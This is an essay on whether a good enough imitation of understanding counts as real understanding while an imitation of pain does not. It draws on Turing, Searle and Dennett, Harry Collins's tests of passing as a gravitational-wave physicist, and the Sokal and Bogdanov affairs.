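# Can intellectual understanding be imitated without becoming real understanding?

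## The question and the argument for treating physics and pain differently

Intellectual understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another. People show it when they explain something, draw an inference, or handle a question they weren't prepared for. Pain, by contrast, is an experience. It consists at least partly in how things feel to the person who has it, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness. Someone imitates a mental state or ability when they produce the behaviour that goes with it, whether or not they have it or intend to deceive. Most people would accept that someone could imitate pain perfectly without feeling any, but it is much less clear that someone could imitate an understanding of physics perfectly without understanding physics.

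Suppose a woman pretends to have a toothache to get out of a meeting. She holds her jaw, lets her coffee go cold before she drinks it, and complains that the ache kept her awake. To be convincing, she has to know how people with toothache behave, act reasonably well, and think quickly if a suspicious colleague offers her ice cream, but she doesn't need to have a toothache.

The other pretender tells a physicist that he is a physicist too. The physicist asks what would happen to the tides if the Moon were twice as far away. The man remembers that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so he wrongly answers that they would be a quarter as high. The Moon raises tides because it pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the Earth's centre. This difference is roughly 2GMr/d³, where G is the gravitational constant, M the Moon's mass, r the Earth's radius and d the distance between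 the Earth and the Moon, so doubling d would shrink the tides to an eighth. The physicist then asks which body would govern the tides. It would be the Sun, which now raises tides a little under half as high as the Moon's. The man could have memorised "an eighth", but not the answer to whatever the physicist thinks of next, and it is hard to say what besides an understanding of tides would keep him answering correctly all evening.

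### The argument in four steps

The thought behind the second case makes an argument:

1. An unlimited imitation of understanding must give right answers to questions that the imitator has never met before.
2. Those answers depend on how the subject's concepts and laws hang together, so whatever produces the answers must track that structure.
3. Tracking the structure across open-ended questions is what understanding is.
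4. So a good enough imitation of understanding is understanding.

In an unlimited examination, experts may ask about anything in the subject for as long as they like. The best-known test of imitation, from Turing's (1950) *Computing machinery and intelligence*, is far weaker. An interrogator in a separate room puts written questions to a man and a woman and tries to work out which is the woman. She tries to help, and the man tries to mislead. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. He expected that in about fifty years machines would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. The test also has a different target. Someone who imitates an understanding of physics has to get the physics right, whereas a machine imitating a person has to hide its skill at arithmetic, and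 Turing supposed that its programmers would have it make mistakes on purpose.

In step 2, an answerer "tracks" a structure if the answers change as a change in the structure would require. Suppose the physicist asks what would happen if gravity weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square. The difference in the Moon's pull across the Earth, which raises the tides, would then fall with the fourth power of the distance, so a Moon twice as far away would raise tides a sixteenth as high. An imitator who tracks the structure would change the answer from an eighth to a sixteenth, but one who has only learnt a phrase would not. Step 2 leaves open what sort of thing does the tracking, and how.

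Most of the disagreement is about step 3. Why should tracking a structure be the same as understanding it, rather than merely a sign of understanding?

Robert Brandom, an American philosopher of language, holds a view of concepts that would partly answer the question. He describes a parrot trained to squawk "red" whenever someone shows it a red thing. The parrot may do this as reliably as any person, but it does not conclude that the thing has a colour or that it is not green, and it would not treat the news that something is scarlet as a reason to call it red. On Brandom's view, the parrot lacks the concept, because having it means knowing what follows from something's being red, what counts as a reason for saying so and what it rules out. Nobody can therefore have only one concept, since having any concept requires knowing its connections with others.

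Mastery of a discourse is this same competence across a whole field: the ability to discuss it as experts do, even on questions one has not prepared for. On Brandom's view, grasping the field's concepts consists in knowing how to work with the connections between them, so such mastery constitutes that grasp and is not just a sign of it. The parrot also shows that experience does not by itself bring understanding, since it presumably sees the red thing perfectly well. Opponents who think that words get their meaning from contact with things, or from what it is like to perceive them, can agree that the parrot lacks the concept but still deny that skill at inference is enough to supply it.

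Ordinary practice supports step 3, though. In the same 1950 paper, Turing remarked that examiners already use his game, with one player left out, to find out whether someone understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". This is the viva voce, or oral examination. He imagined an examiner questioning a candidate who has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate replies that it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the candidate says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick, the genial hero of Dickens's novel, would not mind the comparison. The candidate replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. In a few lines, the candidate has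 had to use metre, the etiquette of compliments, a character from fiction and the fact that a general phrase can exclude unusual cases. Each reply also has to fit the previous ones. Recited answers do badly in a viva because the examiner chooses each question after hearing the last answer.

Examiners might judge understanding by a candidate's answers only because this is a useful rule of thumb, and it would not follow that understanding just is the ability to answer. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science at Radboud University, discusses a more developed account in *BI 225 Henk De Regt* (2025), an interview on the podcast Brain Inspired. He holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can build an explanation of it from a theory and have the skill to work with that theory. One sign of the skill is that they can predict roughly what will happen before they calculate anything. For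 example, a physicist sees at once that tides would be much weaker if the Moon were twice as far away, and works out afterwards that they would be one eighth as strong. De Regt developed this account against an older view that understanding is a feeling that accompanies an explanation, which he associates with Carl Hempel, the leading theorist of scientific explanation in the mid-twentieth century. If Hempel was right about what "understanding" means, it is closer to pain than step 3 allows. But people often have the feeling and turn out to be wrong, and a student who never has it can still pass the exam by answering everything correctly.

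De Regt and his colleagues are working on a benchmark for people and machines, built partly on counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if things had been different. His account requires no particular feeling, so a machine that did well should count as understanding. But he told Brain Inspired that he is "still hesitant to say that it's real understanding". His hesitation matters because his own definition is close to step 3. Either the definition leaves something out, or he hesitates out of habit in how he uses the word "understanding".

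### Where the argument about pain breaks off

The argument about physics fails at its last step when applied to pain. Someone who imitated pain without limit would have to react correctly to ice cream, a dentist's probe, a joke at a bad moment, and countless other things they had not rehearsed. The right reactions depend on how pain works: what sets it off and what relieves it, how it spoils concentration, and how people try to hide it. As with physics, whatever produces the reactions must track all of this. But tracking how people in pain behave is not being in pain. To conclude that the imitator is in pain, we would have to claim that such tracking is what pain is, and the woman with the sound teeth is a counterexample to that claim.

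Turing's original game, in which a man tries to pass as a woman, suggests what a perfect feigner has. In Hofstadter's (1981) *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, a dialogue between three students, one student objects that a man who wins the game has not shown that he is a woman. Sandy, the philosophy student who defends the test, agrees, but replies that his win would show insight into how women think. Similarly, a person who feigns a toothache well needs to understand pain, or at least the behaviour that goes with it, but does not need to be in pain. If that holds generally, every sustained imitation takes some understanding of the thing imitated. Understanding a toothache is plainly different from having one, but it is hard to find anything that someone who imitates an understanding of physics would still be missing.

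That is the asymmetry thesis: a good enough imitation of understanding is understanding, while a perfect imitation of pain need not be pain.

A trace of this asymmetry appears in Turing's quarrel with Geoffrey Jefferson, whose Lister Oration of 1949 Turing quoted at length. Jefferson maintained that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused. It could only signal these feelings artificially, which he called "an easy contrivance". He had a point about feelings, since a recorded groan is easy to produce. Turing's reply was about the viva. He doubted that Jefferson would still speak of an easy contrivance if a machine could keep up answers as good as those about the winter's day. Turing took the phrase to cover something like a recording of a sonnet with a switch to turn it on. He also warned that a critic who accepts no outward evidence of thought cannot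 credit anyone else with a mind. That warning applies equally to pain, because we also learn of other people's pain through their behaviour. But it concerns how we find out about pain, and the asymmetry thesis needs only the claim that the behaviour is not the pain itself.

Hofstadter's Sandy also rejects the thesis, but from the other side. She thinks that emotions are an automatic by-product of the ability to think. She would test a machine on novels and love affairs, because she thinks nobody could discuss them well without grasping human feeling. These examples support her view less than she thinks. Giving advice on a love affair requires knowing what jealousy does to people, but a person can know that without feeling jealous at the time. It is harder to say whether someone who had never felt any emotion could acquire that knowledge, and her argument does not settle the question.

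### Storms and sums

Philosophers often frame the dispute as a question about simulation. Dennett (1978), considering what it would take to write a program for pain, observed that nobody expects to get wet or windblown beside a computer simulating a hurricane. John Searle, an American philosopher and the best-known critic of the idea that running a program could amount to having a mind, made the same point with a rainstorm over London. He argued that a computational model of consciousness is not conscious, just as a model of the storm doesn't get anyone wet.

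Simulating addition, unlike simulating a storm, produces the real thing. Suppose a programmer simulates every gear of an adding machine and types in 17 and 25. The simulated gears turn and the screen shows 42. No metal gears have moved, but the computer has added 17 and 25. A simulated storm can't soak anyone because it contains no water, whereas adding only requires arriving at the correct total, so a simulation that does this every time is adding.

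The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes "weak AI" as the view that computers only simulate thought, and that even their calculation is merely "as-if" calculation. In Hofstadter's dialogue, the biology student, Pat, suggests something similar about a cash register, which gets the right answers without understanding them. Sandy agrees that the register does not feel what a schoolchild feels when doing arithmetic, but asks whether that feeling was ever part of what "calculation" meant. It seems not, since nobody calls the register's total an "as-if" total, and a shopper who pays it has paid the right amount.

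Searle thought understanding resembles the storm rather than the sum. In June 1982 The New York Review of Books printed an exchange between him and Dennett, who had edited a book with Hofstadter that attacked Searle's views. Searle relied on his thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. He concluded from it that a program manipulates symbols by rule and has no way of attaching meanings to them. He argued that brains do attach meanings, because of their particular biology, and that a robot could match human behaviour exactly without having any mental states. He drew a comparison with steam and electric locomotives, which can pull the same train at the same speed on quite different internal principles.

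Dennett's answer, in the same exchange in The New York Review of Books, was closer to the example of the sum. A computer that runs an oil refinery really controls it, rather than simulating control. Dennett called such abilities "control powers", and he argued that anything that duplicated all of a brain's control powers would be a working brain, much as anything with all the causal powers of oxygen is oxygen. Hofstadter gives Sandy a related argument. Billions of physically different brains all support thinking, so what matters must be the pattern they share, and the same pattern in another medium would be thinking too.

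Searle's locomotive example supports his view less than he supposed, because the electric engine actually pulls the train rather than simulating pulling it. The example therefore leaves open whether "understanding" is a word like "pulling", which names something done by whatever means, or a phrase like "burning coal", which names one way of doing it. It does challenge the inference in step 2 from right answers to a structure that the answerer must be tracking. If very different mechanisms can produce the same performance, perhaps some of them do nothing that deserves to be called tracking. Sandy thinks of questions as a probe, like the particles that physicists fire at an atom to learn its structure from the way they scatter. Chris, the physics student, answers that this only yields hypotheses about what is inside, and that minds are much more complicated than atoms.

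The storm comparison cannot settle the question by itself. Reichert makes this case about consciousness in *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument against the possibility of AI*, using his colleague Shamil Chandaria's example of a simulated pocket calculator, which calculates even though it is not made of plastic and wires. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like the calculating or more like the plastic, so repeating that a simulation is only a simulation assumes an answer. The same point applies to understanding, but there we already have some reason to group it with the calculating, since examiners identify understanding by what people can do with a subject.

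Neither camp gives the asymmetry thesis much support. Searle holds that understanding and pain can both be simulated without being real, as a storm can. Dennett and Hofstadter tend to treat both as more like a sum, which is real even when a simulation computes it, and Searle accused them of being committed to the view that a contraption of beer cans could really feel thirsty. Someone who wants to treat physics and pain differently has to side with Dennett and Hofstadter on understanding and with Searle on pain, and explain why the two cases differ. The obvious explanation is that people identify understanding by what it enables a person to do and pain by how it feels. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has drawn a similar distinction, between mental acts and states of consciousness. Murphy (2025) finds the distinction useful but objects that it is stipulative, so a machine might count as conscious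 in one sense simply because of how Birnbacher defines his words.

The asymmetry thesis is open to the same complaint, since it is trivially true if "understanding" just means the ability to answer. It still has content because the definition can be checked against how people judge understanding. Teachers, examiners and colleagues do judge it by the ability to answer, and a physicist who learnt that a colleague had never had the "click" would not conclude that the colleague's work was a sham, whereas a dentist who learnt that a patient felt nothing would conclude that there had been no toothache. These judgements are evidence of how people use the words "understanding" and "pain". That may be good evidence of what the words refer to, but it is not proof.

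### Being understanding and becoming it

Talk of imitation turning into understanding conflates two claims. The constitutive claim is that anything that could imitate understanding without limit would thereby have it. This claim is about what understanding is, and it is the conclusion of the four steps. The developmental claim is that practising the imitation tends to make the imitator develop understanding. This claim is about learning, and it could be true or false on any account of what understanding is.

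Suppose the sham physicist, embarrassed about the tides, reads up on them so that he can bluff better next time. Another physicist catches him on something else, and he reads up on that too. After two years he can derive the inverse-cube rule. If most bluffers went this way, the developmental claim would be well supported. This would not support the constitutive claim, because a defender of Searle could say that the man had developed a real grasp of meanings during those two years, and that this grasp now produced his answers. Perhaps, though, most bluffers only learn to change the subject. Sandy would rightly be suspicious of anyone who consistently avoided certain topics. The developmental claim would then be false as a generalisation about people, but it could still be true that anyone who managed to answer without limit would understand.

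The two claims therefore need different evidence. To test the developmental claim, one would compare imitators before and after practice, ideally alongside people who had not practised. To test the constitutive claim, one would look for a counterexample, an imitator who could handle any question in a field but understood none of it. Any actual examination ends, so a long run of right answers can make it likely that an imitator could handle any question, but cannot establish it. There is little reason to believe the developmental claim about pain, since nobody expects the woman to get a bad tooth from practising wincing for a week.

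Each kind of case bears on a particular part of the argument. Hoax papers and students who recite physics test whether an imitation that fooled its judges was ever unlimited, as step 1 requires. The sociologist Harry Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in written tests without ever having done the physics. His case tests step 3, because he could talk about the field but not work in it. Colour-blind and blind people who talk about sight test step 3 where it is most vulnerable, because their subject is itself an experience. People who feign pain, and people who have never felt any, test whether the parallel argument about pain does fail after step 2. Searle's Chinese Room is a direct objection to step 3. The Summation Room, another thought experiment about a rule book, tests step 2 by raising the possibility that stored answers could replace tracking. Neural networks trained to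 imitate also test step 2, because researchers can look inside them for the structure. They test the developmental claim too, because they learn by practising imitation.

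## A sociologist who passed as a gravitational-wave physicist

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, has spent much of his career among physicists who look for gravitational waves. These ripples in space and time, produced by events such as the collision of two dense stars, very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, recalls that he did eight interviews for his doctoral research in 1972 and fourteen more in 1975 and 1976. For about ten years from the mid-1990s, he travelled to almost every conference and workshop the physicists held, and he spent more time with them than with other sociologists.

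By then Collins could hold his own talking physics with them over lunch, but he could not do a calculation, help build the apparatus or contribute to a paper. He called what he had interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a specialist field's language, gained by talking with its members without doing their work. The ability to do that work is contributory expertise, and a working physicist normally has both kinds.

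### An argument about noise

In 2000 Collins got into a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves using interferometers with arms four kilometres long. An interferometer sends laser light down two arms at right angles and compares the beams reflected by mirrors at the far ends. A passing wave lengthens one arm while it shortens the other. Barish thought the project had already learned what it needed to know about noise (any disturbance that could hide a wave) from a prototype with forty-metre arms. Because a wave changes the length of a longer arm more, the big instrument would only need to keep its noise as low as the prototype's, and its arms, a hundred times longer, would supply the rest of the sensitivity.

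Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, print part of the transcript, including a note in which Collins challenges readers to work out what he said next. He asked whether the prototype had been running with power recycling, which sends escaping light back into the instrument. Barish said it had not. The four-kilometre version would need it, because longer arms need more light, so Collins asked whether power recycling might add noise that the prototype could not have revealed. Barish agreed that it might, but called this "technical" noise, which takes hard work to remove but is not a fundamental obstacle.

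Like Turing's examination candidate in the viva, Collins had to find a reply to an argument he had just heard, and his reply depended on how length, light and noise are connected. He was putting the case of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, and may have learnt about the weakness in the prototype from him, but he still had to see that it answered Barish's point.

### Learning the language without the practice

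Collins and Robert Evans, his colleague at Cardiff, explain Collins's fluency by what they call the separation principle. A community needs both its practices and its language, since nobody would talk about topspin if nobody played tennis, but they argue that an individual can come to understand the practice from the talk alone. In their view, someone who has only talked with tennis players can understand serving as well as a player does for the purpose of making technical judgements, though talking won't teach them to serve.

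They also propose a bolder claim, the strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that in any test that uses only language, a person with interactional expertise alone can in principle do as well as a person who does the work. The hypothesis is about mastery of a discourse, and they offer it as a conjecture for others to try to refute. Their own attempts to refute it include tests with colour-blind and blind people.

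Collins and Evans define "understanding" as the kind that conversation or questions and answers can test. This makes step 3 of the argument true by definition, because a person who can keep giving the right answers counts as understanding. Anyone who doubts step 3 will doubt the definition too. Collins's case is still informative, because it bears on two questions that no definition can settle: whether someone who cannot do the work can give the right answers, and what he has learnt if he can.

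### The first test

Collins and his colleagues reported the first test in *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006). A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered them by email. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers and tried to identify which was Collins's. Seven could not tell, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

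Some people who wrote about the test at the time thought that seven judges had picked Collins, including the physicist Victor Rivelles in a blog post, *Another hoax in physics?* (2006). The news agency report *Faking it for physicists* (2006) agrees with Collins's own count, in which those seven were undecided. Seven votes for Collins would have meant that he seemed more like a physicist than the physicist did, while seven undecided judges suggest only that they found no difference they trusted.

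One of the questions Rivelles quotes is whether a radio wave could have the same result as a gravitational wave if the mirrors at the ends of an interferometer's two arms carried equal and opposite electric charges. Suppose one arm runs east from the corner and ends in a positively charged mirror, while the other runs north and ends in a negatively charged one. A radio wave carries an electric field, which pushes positive and negative charges in opposite directions. When the field points north-east, it pushes the positive mirror away from the corner and the negative mirror towards it, so one arm grows and the other shrinks. When the field reverses, so do the changes in the arms. A radio wave with the right direction and frequency could therefore have the same result as a gravitational wave. Working this out requires a clear idea of what each wave does to a mirror, but no algebra.

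Rivelles did not think the questions were trivial, but he remarked that anyone who knows some physics can justify any answer, right or wrong. The judges were trying to identify the sociologist, not marking for accuracy, so they could have missed a plausible mistake. But general knowledge of the subject was not enough to pass. Evans had not spent years among the physicists, and Plaisance and Kennedy (2014) note in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise* that he also took the test and failed, although he knew a lot about gravitational waves.

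The organisers kept out personal questions, such as who had supervised the answerer's doctorate and what that supervisor wore. They also edited out obvious signs of style and had the judges focus on the substance of the answers. Those precautions were fair, because someone can understand physics without having had a supervisor. The organisers' ban on mathematical questions is much harder to defend.

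### The second test

After the mid-2000s Collins saw less of the physicists and suspected that his expertise was fading, so in 2015 he took a more elaborate test. Sathyaprakash, a physics professor at Cardiff, set eight new questions. Collins answered them, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. The markers received the 72 answers in random order. They gave an answer 4 points if its author seemed to know gravitational-wave physics, 3 if the author seemed to understand it, 2 if the author was unconvincing and 1 if the author seemed not to know it. A set of eight answers could therefore score between 8 and 32.

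| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 informed social scientists | Marks from 2 ordinary social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 other physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 informed social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |

The specialists in the first column put Collins just behind their colleagues and well ahead of everyone else. The other physicists did only slightly better than the social scientists, and both groups averaged little more than "unconvincing". When ordinary social scientists were the judges, they gave everyone roughly the same mark. Convincing them is therefore almost no evidence of understanding, since they couldn't tell other social scientists' answers from the specialists' either.

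One question was how a detector's sensitivity would improve at different frequencies if an experimentalist made its laser ten times as powerful, leaving aside noise from heat in the mirrors. The word "improve" is misleading, because the sensitivity could get worse at low frequencies. Photons arrive at random, so their number fluctuates. With ten times as many photons, the fluctuation shrinks relative to the total by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. This noise sets the limit at high frequencies, where the detector would become about three times as sensitive. To answer well, a person also has to know that the photons push on the mirrors. The fluctuations in this push grow, also by a factor of √10. Heavy mirrors respond mostly to slow pushes, so the detector would become less sensitive at low frequencies wherever these fluctuations are the main source of noise.

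The test compared Collins with only three specialists, and because he gives only their average, we can't tell whether his score of 25 fell within their range. He later asked two physicists from another university, who worked in optics and particle physics, to mark the same answers. One gave nearly the same marks to everyone. The other gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25 but Collins only 19, barely ahead of the other physicists and the informed social scientists, who got 18 each. Collins found this puzzling and wondered whether the marker had reacted to his style. That could be right, although it is odd that an outsider saw a gap that four specialist markers missed.

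### An answer ten years out of date

Collins also marked the answers himself, four months after writing his own, and recognised only two of his. He gave the gravitational-wave physicists 23 and himself 28. He put part of the difference down to people's tendency to think their own answers right, and part to a careless mark. But he also investigated his low marks for the physicists. The most revealing case was a question about the Einstein Telescope, a proposed underground detector that would operate at very low temperatures. Sathyaprakash had asked which kinds of noise this design would reduce.

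Collins thought the main reason for going underground was to escape gravity gradients. Any mass that moves near a mirror changes the gravitational pull on it, and nothing can shield the mirror from gravity. He thought the trouble came mostly from wind, which changes the density of the air and therefore its pull on the mirrors, and that a fairly shallow tunnel would help. He marked the physicists down because they had answered differently.

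After many inquiries, Collins found that he was the one who was wrong. He had repeated what physicists believed when he was last close to them. They had since come to think that the effect of the air was small and that the serious problem was the gravitational pull of tiny ripples in the ground, caused by seismic noise. A detector has to go much deeper to escape these, but few people were considering that because there were other ways to compensate. Collins traced the change through two review articles. In 2000 Ju, Blair and Zhao connected gravity gradients with tides and weather, but in 2011 Pitkin and his co-authors wrote that the gradients came mainly from seismic surface waves.

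Collins may have been repeating what physicists said without understanding it, or he may have understood the subject but fallen out of date. One reason to think he was repeating it is that he had no way to catch the error himself and had to wait for someone to tell him. A physicist who doubted the story about wind could estimate how strongly moving air pulls on a mirror and compare that with the pull of moving ground.

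But people who merely recite do not usually make this kind of mistake. Collins's answer was coherent. Wind moves air, air pulls on mirrors, and a modest depth gets the mirrors away from the air. Once he learnt that the moving mass was mostly ground, he could explain why a detector would have to go deeper. He also noticed that the physicists' answers conflicted with his own and marked them accordingly, which the parrot that squawks "red" could not do. A physicist who had worked on these detectors until she retired in 2005 might well have given the same answer, and nobody would conclude that she had never understood them.

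So the mistake looks more like an out-of-date expert's than a reciter's. Still, although Collins knew what depended on what, he relied on others for the sizes of the effects. That is a real gap in understanding, because both stories about gravity gradients are true and only the sizes show which one matters. Physicists also take many sizes on trust, since nobody has time to recalculate everything, but unlike Collins, they can check some of them.

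He regards knowing whom to trust as part of technical expertise, and the part he most felt he had lost. In September 2015, when LIGO picked up the signal that became the first detection, he saved 104 emails from the first two days of discussion. They came from 45 people, and he knew only about 20 of them. He reckoned that a few years earlier he would have known about 40, and so would have known how seriously to take each message. He thought a short conversation could have corrected his mistake about gravity gradients, but it takes years to learn which members of a community to believe.

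### Whether it amounted to understanding

Collins insists that the first test was "not a hoax but a demonstration of genuine understanding". Many scientists had a milder reaction. The blog post *Scientific Expert or Not. Does it matter?* described him as a talented amateur and said that no scientist would be surprised if such a person answered qualitative questions well. A commenter who signed as "Harry", evidently Collins, replied that fully trained researchers from outside the field could not do it. The second test supports his claim.

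The most serious objection is that the test banned mathematical questions. *Spot the physicist*, Physics World's review of Collins and Evans's 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, points out that a single mathematical problem would have exposed the sociologist. Collins and Evans had defended the ban by arguing that physicists don't use mathematics when they talk in meetings, referee papers or judge grant proposals, and that many don't need it at all. The reviewer found this so unlikely that he asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said mathematics was central to his own work.

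The defence may be good enough for meetings. If physicists can judge a proposal without calculating, perhaps someone who is unable to calculate can judge it too. But step 1 of the argument describes an imitation that passes an unlimited examination, in which experts may ask about anything. The experts who questioned Collins could not, so he never gave that kind of imitation. It is also hard to accept that calculating is part of doing physics but not of understanding it, in the way that serving is part of playing tennis but not of understanding it. Without calculating, a person can see that a more distant Moon would raise weaker tides, but not how much weaker. Calculation lets physicists follow the connections in their subject further than they can in words, so someone who can't calculate misses some of what there is to understand. Collins once tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave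 data analysis for himself. He and Evans later called the attempt "futile", and it led to another heated argument with the physicists.

The Physics World reviewer also thought that a physicist from another field would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist with interactional expertise. The 2015 marks count somewhat against this, since the other physicists scored 19 to Collins's 25. The best of them was fairly well informed, having attended seminars on gravitational waves for years and read papers on the subject as a member of review committees. But the reviewer could still be right about refereeing, because a referee may need to check a calculation or data analysis, and nobody asked Collins to do that.

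He also complained that Collins and Evans had built a general theory on one case. In the first test one man had answered seven questions for nine judges, and the second test added eight questions and four specialist markers. Collins and Evans admit that tests of individuals are rare, that such experiments are messy, and that it is hard to show that someone who passes has learnt from talk alone. Even Collins had not relied on talk alone, since he had also visited laboratories and read papers.

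The philosopher Mads Goddiksen raised a different difficulty, which *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise* (Reyes-Galindo and Duarte, 2015) describes and responds to. Goddiksen distinguishes interactional expertise from "imitational expertise", the ability to pass an Imitation Game, a question-and-answer test in which judges try to tell a pretender from a genuine member of a group. A person might pass, or talk fruitfully with physicists, while meaning something different by the words. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte reply that interactional experts by definition share the community's meanings, which they acquire by living among its members. Much of a community's knowledge is tacit, which means its members rely on it without putting it into words. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), Collins likewise said that people have to belong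 to an expert community to acquire its tacit knowledge, including which published work to ignore.

That reply explains how the word "interactional" is meant to be used, but a definition can't establish whether a particular person who passed shares the physicists' meanings. The length of the test matters more. If Collins had meant something different by "noise", he would sooner or later have drawn a conclusion or accepted a reason that no physicist would. This probably would have come out during ten years of conversation with people who corrected him, but it might not in seven questions, so those conversations are better evidence of shared meanings than his test results are.

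Plaisance and Kennedy have almost the opposite complaint, that the Imitation Game sets too high a standard. They mention AIDS activists who learnt the language of medicine well enough to change how researchers ran drug trials. These activists might have failed such a game because they criticised the researchers' assumptions or spoke differently, whereas Collins had a doctorate and worked at a university, like the physicists he imitated. Plaisance and Kennedy would rather ask whether a person can interact with experts in ways that both sides find fruitful. Collins and Evans answer that they never made passing a requirement. But they want to keep the standard high, because otherwise people who feel strongly about a subject, such as parents who believe that a vaccine caused their child's autism, could claim expertise in it.

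Most of that dispute is about who should have a say in scientific decisions. Plaisance and Kennedy accept that passing the game is "almost certainly sufficient" for interactional expertise, and dispute only whether it is necessary. Accepting this does not commit them to the constitutive claim, because someone could grant that Collins had mastered the physicists' language and still ask whether mastering the language is the same as understanding the physics.

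### What ten years of conversation changed

This case supports fairly well the developmental claim that practising the imitation tends to produce understanding. Collins came to the field as an outsider and, after years of taking part in its conversations, gave answers that specialists could not tell from a colleague's. Evans, who had learnt about the subject without joining in, failed. When Collins spent less time with the physicists, his answers began to go out of date. We would expect this pattern if taking part in the conversations had produced the understanding.

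This is still only one man's history. Nobody gave Collins a comparable test in 1972 or the early 1990s, and the first Imitation Game wasn't scored, so his 25 in 2015 can't be compared with an earlier result. The evidence that his expertise faded comes mainly from his own study of his mistakes. He was also an unusual imitator, because for most of those years he wasn't trying to pass as a physicist. He told the physicists who he was, asked them to explain things and argued when he disagreed, which gave them chances to correct him. A bluffer who changes the subject misses those corrections. Collins's case therefore supports the developmental claim for people who join a conversation openly and let others correct them, but it provides little evidence about people who only want to avoid being found out.

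Collins's case cannot support the constitutive claim. Searle could accept every mark in the table and say that Collins had learnt what the words meant, as his defender could say of the sham physicist who read up on the tides. Collins had spent ten years learning, so his case isn't one that Searle and Dennett would dispute. They would disagree only about someone who gave the same answers without having learnt what the words meant.

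## Hoax papers and students who recite physics

The argument for treating physics and pain differently would fail if someone could keep giving an expert's answers without knowing what the words meant. Something like this seems to happen quite often. Journals have published papers that specialists found meaningless, and students who pass physics exams often get a simple question about two colliding vehicles wrong.

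### Nonsense in print

In 1996 Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, published an article in Social Text, a journal of cultural studies. He claimed that quantum gravity, a still speculative theory of space and time at extremely small scales, supports progressive politics. He had deliberately filled the article with nonsense. For example, he connected the axiom of equality in set theory with nineteenth-century liberalism, although the axiom states only that two sets are identical if and only if they have the same members. *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies* explains that Sokal wanted to find out whether a leading journal would print nonsense that sounded good and flattered its editors' politics. He wrote the article so that any undergraduate in physics or mathematics would recognize it as a spoof.

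The editors judged the article without consulting a physicist. They could have questioned Sokal, but according to New World Encyclopedia's *Sokal affair*, they asked him only to cut much of the philosophical speculation and most of the footnotes. They found him uncooperative and published the article anyway because of his credentials. They later said it hadn't needed peer review because it wasn't offered as a contribution to physics. Nobody caught the hoax before Sokal revealed it in the magazine Lingua Franca.

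The hoax is a poor counterexample to the argument, because Sokal understood physics. He needed to, since he was planting mistakes that a physicist would notice and the editors wouldn't. The editors' approval was no evidence of understanding, and neither were the marks given by the ordinary social scientists in Collins's second test, who couldn't tell specialists from anyone else. A hoaxer who knew no physics might have been published too, but Sokal's experiment, which he admitted was uncontrolled, doesn't show whether that would have happened.

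Physicists themselves judged the work of Igor and Grichka Bogdanov, French twins who presented television programmes about science. The University of Burgundy gave Grichka a doctorate in mathematics in 1999. Igor's committee failed him on the same day, but his advisers agreed to let him have a doctorate if he published three papers in peer-reviewed journals. He published them and received a doctorate in physics in 2002. That October a rumour spread among physicists that the brothers' theses and papers were a hoax. The brothers indignantly denied it. In *The Bogdanoff Affair*, Baez (2010) thought they had lost too much face for a hoax to be plausible.

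Physicists disagreed about the work. Roman Jackiw of MIT, who had approved Igor's thesis, said that its ideas "could possibly make sense" and that he asked only for some originality and familiarity with the jargon. Jac Verbaarschot, another reviewer, had ranked it among the best he had seen in recent years. Lee Smolin thought the papers were at best wrong, and more likely words with no calculations behind them. John Baez, a mathematical physicist who knew almost all the technical terms, thought the theses were gibberish. Ignatios Antoniadis, who had approved Grichka's thesis, later told Le Monde that he had read it quickly and indulgently and had been completely mistaken.

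One of Igor's papers was about a Foucault pendulum, a long pendulum whose plane of swing slowly turns as the Earth rotates. Igor wrote that this plane is always aligned with the initial singularity, or big bang. Baez objected that the big bang happened everywhere, so a plane has no particular place to line up with. If every plane counts as aligned, the statement is true however the pendulum swings, so it can't explain the direction of the swing.

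The referees could have asked about this. *The Bogdanov Affair* (Baez, 2004) includes three of their reports, two of which mostly summarised the paper and corrected its spelling and style. The referee for *Classical and Quantum Gravity* also requested many clarifications, but the journal accepted the paper, and its editorial board later agreed that it should not have. Eli Hawkins refereed another of the papers for a different journal and recommended rejection.

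Baez asked the questions himself on an internet discussion group for physicists. Igor had claimed that "at 0 scale" the observables (the quantities that a theory lets one measure) must be replaced by certain mathematical objects. In *Dialog with the Bogdanovs (Part 2)*, Baez (2002) asked him what "0 scale" meant, which theory the observables belonged to, why they had to be replaced, and what any of this had to do with a pendulum. Igor had also described a theory as "independent of the Hamiltonian", the quantity that determines how a system changes over time. Baez replied that a theory whose Hamiltonian is zero still depends on it. Similarly, a man with no money in the bank still depends on his balance, because a change in it would affect him. The exchange gradually stopped while the brothers were defending their misuse of basic mathematical terms.

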